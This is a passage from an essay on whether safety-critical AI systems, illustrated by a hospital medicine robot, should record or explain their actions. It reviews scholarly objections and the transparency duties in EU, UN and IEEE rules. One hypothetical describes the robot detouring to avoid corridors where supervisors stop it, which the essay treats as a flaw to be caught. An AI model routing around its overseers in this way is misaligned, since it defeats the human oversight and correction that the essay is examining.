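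London concludes that people should use a system only for the judgement its data support. That is sound, but someone first has to notice that the data don't support the judgement. More testing on similar records wouldn't have revealed this, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. The researchers noticed the problem because it appeared as a rule in a readable model trained on the same data.

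A drug also stays the same after approval, while the medicine robot's software and the buildings it works in change. London's method can account for these changes by requiring new trials, but going by the figures above, monthly updates would leave no time to finish them.

Buijsman instead replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good outcomes when a person makes the final decision. In one study he cites, recruiters using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they paid less attention. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, which can't help patients if clinicians don't use it.

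Both replies concern systems that advise people. When the robot turns at the trolley, it acts on its own choice, so its accuracy directly affects what happens to the patient. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, outcomes give no reason to reject it. He also argues that people need to know a system's reasons to correct it after a mistake. This applies to robots too, so explanations can make later versions safer even if they don't improve the current trip.

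Buijsman prefers to keep opaque software away from the final decision. He describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run instead of diagnosing the patient. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis without mentioning the software. Similarly, an opaque network could propose several routes for a robot, and a readable planner could choose among them. This wouldn't help with fast movements that a network produces directly. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous systems but not for medical AI in general.

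### Whether the duty belongs to decisions or to systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that a rule requiring AI to be explainable applies the requirement to the wrong thing. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, because dancing hurts nobody. The harmful action needs an explanation, so it would be odd to demand that children in general be explainable.

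Robbins warns that a general rule requiring explanations would also ban useful software, such as a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it detects cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. He would judge the program by that record. The worst case he considers is that it misses an arrest the operator would have missed anyway, though he notes the concern that operators may come to rely on it.

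This is a good reason not to require the medicine robot to explain every turn it makes. But even if it has to explain an action only after someone is injured, it must already have recorded its beliefs and options by then. The robot makes thousands of choices in a shift, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will hurt someone. It may nudge a hundred drip stands harmlessly before it pulls out a patient's line. The duty to explain may apply to individual actions, but engineers can meet it only by building the system to keep these records.

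Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful for controlling a decision only if a person can tell whether the reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He therefore concludes that machine learning shouldn't make decisions that require an explanation.

The catch works well for his main example, a loan, where a bank can list income and debt as acceptable reasons, but not for a robot that has to see. Everyone agrees that "a patient is ahead" is a good reason to stop, but nobody can write a conventional program that reliably recognises patients in camera images.

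People can also recognise bad reasons that they would never have thought to list in advance. An engineer who reads that the robot took a detour because supervisors often stop it in the main corridor knows at once that something is wrong. Robbins accepts that explanations can teach people new considerations, and suggests writing these into conventional software afterwards. The engineer would be doing roughly the same thing when she changed the robot's objective.

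Robbins comes close to arguing for explanation in safety work when he discusses self-driving cars. He agrees that if a car swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, knowing the cause would help prevent it from happening again. But he objects that this doesn't cover harms nobody notices, such as a wrongly refused loan. Most physical injuries are easier to notice.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* goes further than Robbins. It argues that the explanations people want from automated systems may be difficult or impossible to get, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. If a robot maker can't faithfully explain a learned component, a law requiring an explanation will probably lead the maker to supply one that is plausible but not faithful.

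### What a reasonable requirement would include

These objections count against requiring every system to explain everything, but they allow a narrower rule. Every safety-critical goal-driven system should record its goal, its beliefs and the options it scored, as far as its design has them, so that people can investigate any action later. Storage is cheap, and keeping the record doesn't make the system less accurate.

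Safety-critical systems should be required to explain their actions during operation only where someone has time to use the explanation. The maker should also have to show that the explanations help people find faults deliberately planted in tests. Where a learned network has no readable goals or options, the maker should have to say so and accept lower speeds, stricter limits on force, or longer trials. This would encourage makers to use readable parts where they can, without banning the networks that robots use to see.

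### What the law requires in late 2026

Laws often use the word "transparency" for four different duties, and a robot can meet some without meeting the others. The duty to record means the medicine robot keeps a log. The duty to inform means the hospital gets a manual describing what the robot can and can't do. The duty to enable oversight means somebody can watch the robot and stop it. The duty to explain a particular action means somebody can find out why the robot turned at the trolley on Tuesday.

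| Rule | Record | Inform | Enable oversight | Explain a particular action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Instructions for the organisation using the system | People can interpret, override and stop it | Only for certain decisions about people |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Data on safety-related decisions | Instructions for use | People can correct the machine at all times | What it plans to do and why, where relevant |
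| UN Regulation No. 157 | Time-stamped driving events | System status and takeover requests | The driver can take over | No |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Higher levels include reasons | Begins at the lowest levels | Not its main subject | Higher levels |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is used in a listed area, such as education or asylum, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by listed EU safety laws. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the technical requirements. Article 12 requires record-keeping, Article 13 requires information for deployers (the organisations that use the system), and Article 14 requires human oversight.

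None of these articles requires a system to answer a question such as "why did you turn at the trolley?" Article 12 requires a log of events, which can omit the reasons for them. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. It mentions features that help explain an output, but only for systems that have them.

Article 14 also requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce this, because proving over-reliance often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They also point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the deployer's working conditions can also cause the bias. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that awareness may not help much.

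Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer of what part the system played in them. This right suits a rejected job applicant but would do little for the patient at the trolley, because the robot's turn was not a decision the hospital made about her based on the robot's output.

Companies don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the listed safety laws.

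Makers who build on another company's model may still have trouble complying. Punzi and colleagues studied this problem in recruitment software and found that the company responsible for the finished system may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. A robot maker that buys a vision-language-action model could likewise have to document a component whose training data it has never seen.

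#### Machines and cars

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, it requires control systems that keep them within a defined task and space. This kind of fixed limit works without the machine explaining itself. The machines must also be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

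The regulation's section on ergonomics comes closer to a duty to explain. Where relevant, such machines must tell operators in an understandable way what they are about to do and why. This covers planned actions, which a supervisor can still prevent. But "where relevant" leaves much to the maker's judgment, and the duty is towards operators, so it doesn't clearly include a patient in the corridor. The regulation also includes no test for whether the stated reason is the real one.

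Cars have their own approval rules, and most of the AI Act's high-risk articles don't apply to them directly. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It requires a recorder that logs when the system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. This record can show whether the car or the person was driving, but it wouldn't have shown that the software in the Uber test car kept relabelling a pedestrian. Investigators learned that from the company's own data.

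#### IEEE 7001

The voluntary standard IEEE 7001 distinguishes more finely between kinds of transparency than any of these laws. For each group of people, it sets levels from 0, no transparency, to 5. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues described, the levels for users were:

- Level 1: a manual with examples of how the system behaves.
- Level 2: interactive training, so that users can rehearse.
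- Level 3: a brief explanation of the system's latest action, on request.
- Level 4: an answer to what the system would do in a given situation.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation.

Level 3 is the first level that requires a system to explain a particular action. A robot with an excellent manual and a training simulator therefore reaches only level 2, although its maker could reasonably advertise it as transparent.

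The standard lets a buyer specify what it wants and check what it gets, rather than setting one level for every machine. The hospital could ask for level 3 for nurses and level 4 for investigators, whose log would then include the reasons for the robot's decisions. It would have to write its own terms for the live supervisor, who doesn't quite fit any of the standard's groups. Those terms could require the robot to show its list of nearby objects on the camera picture without being asked. They could also require the maker to delete a person from the list in a test and show that the planned path changes.
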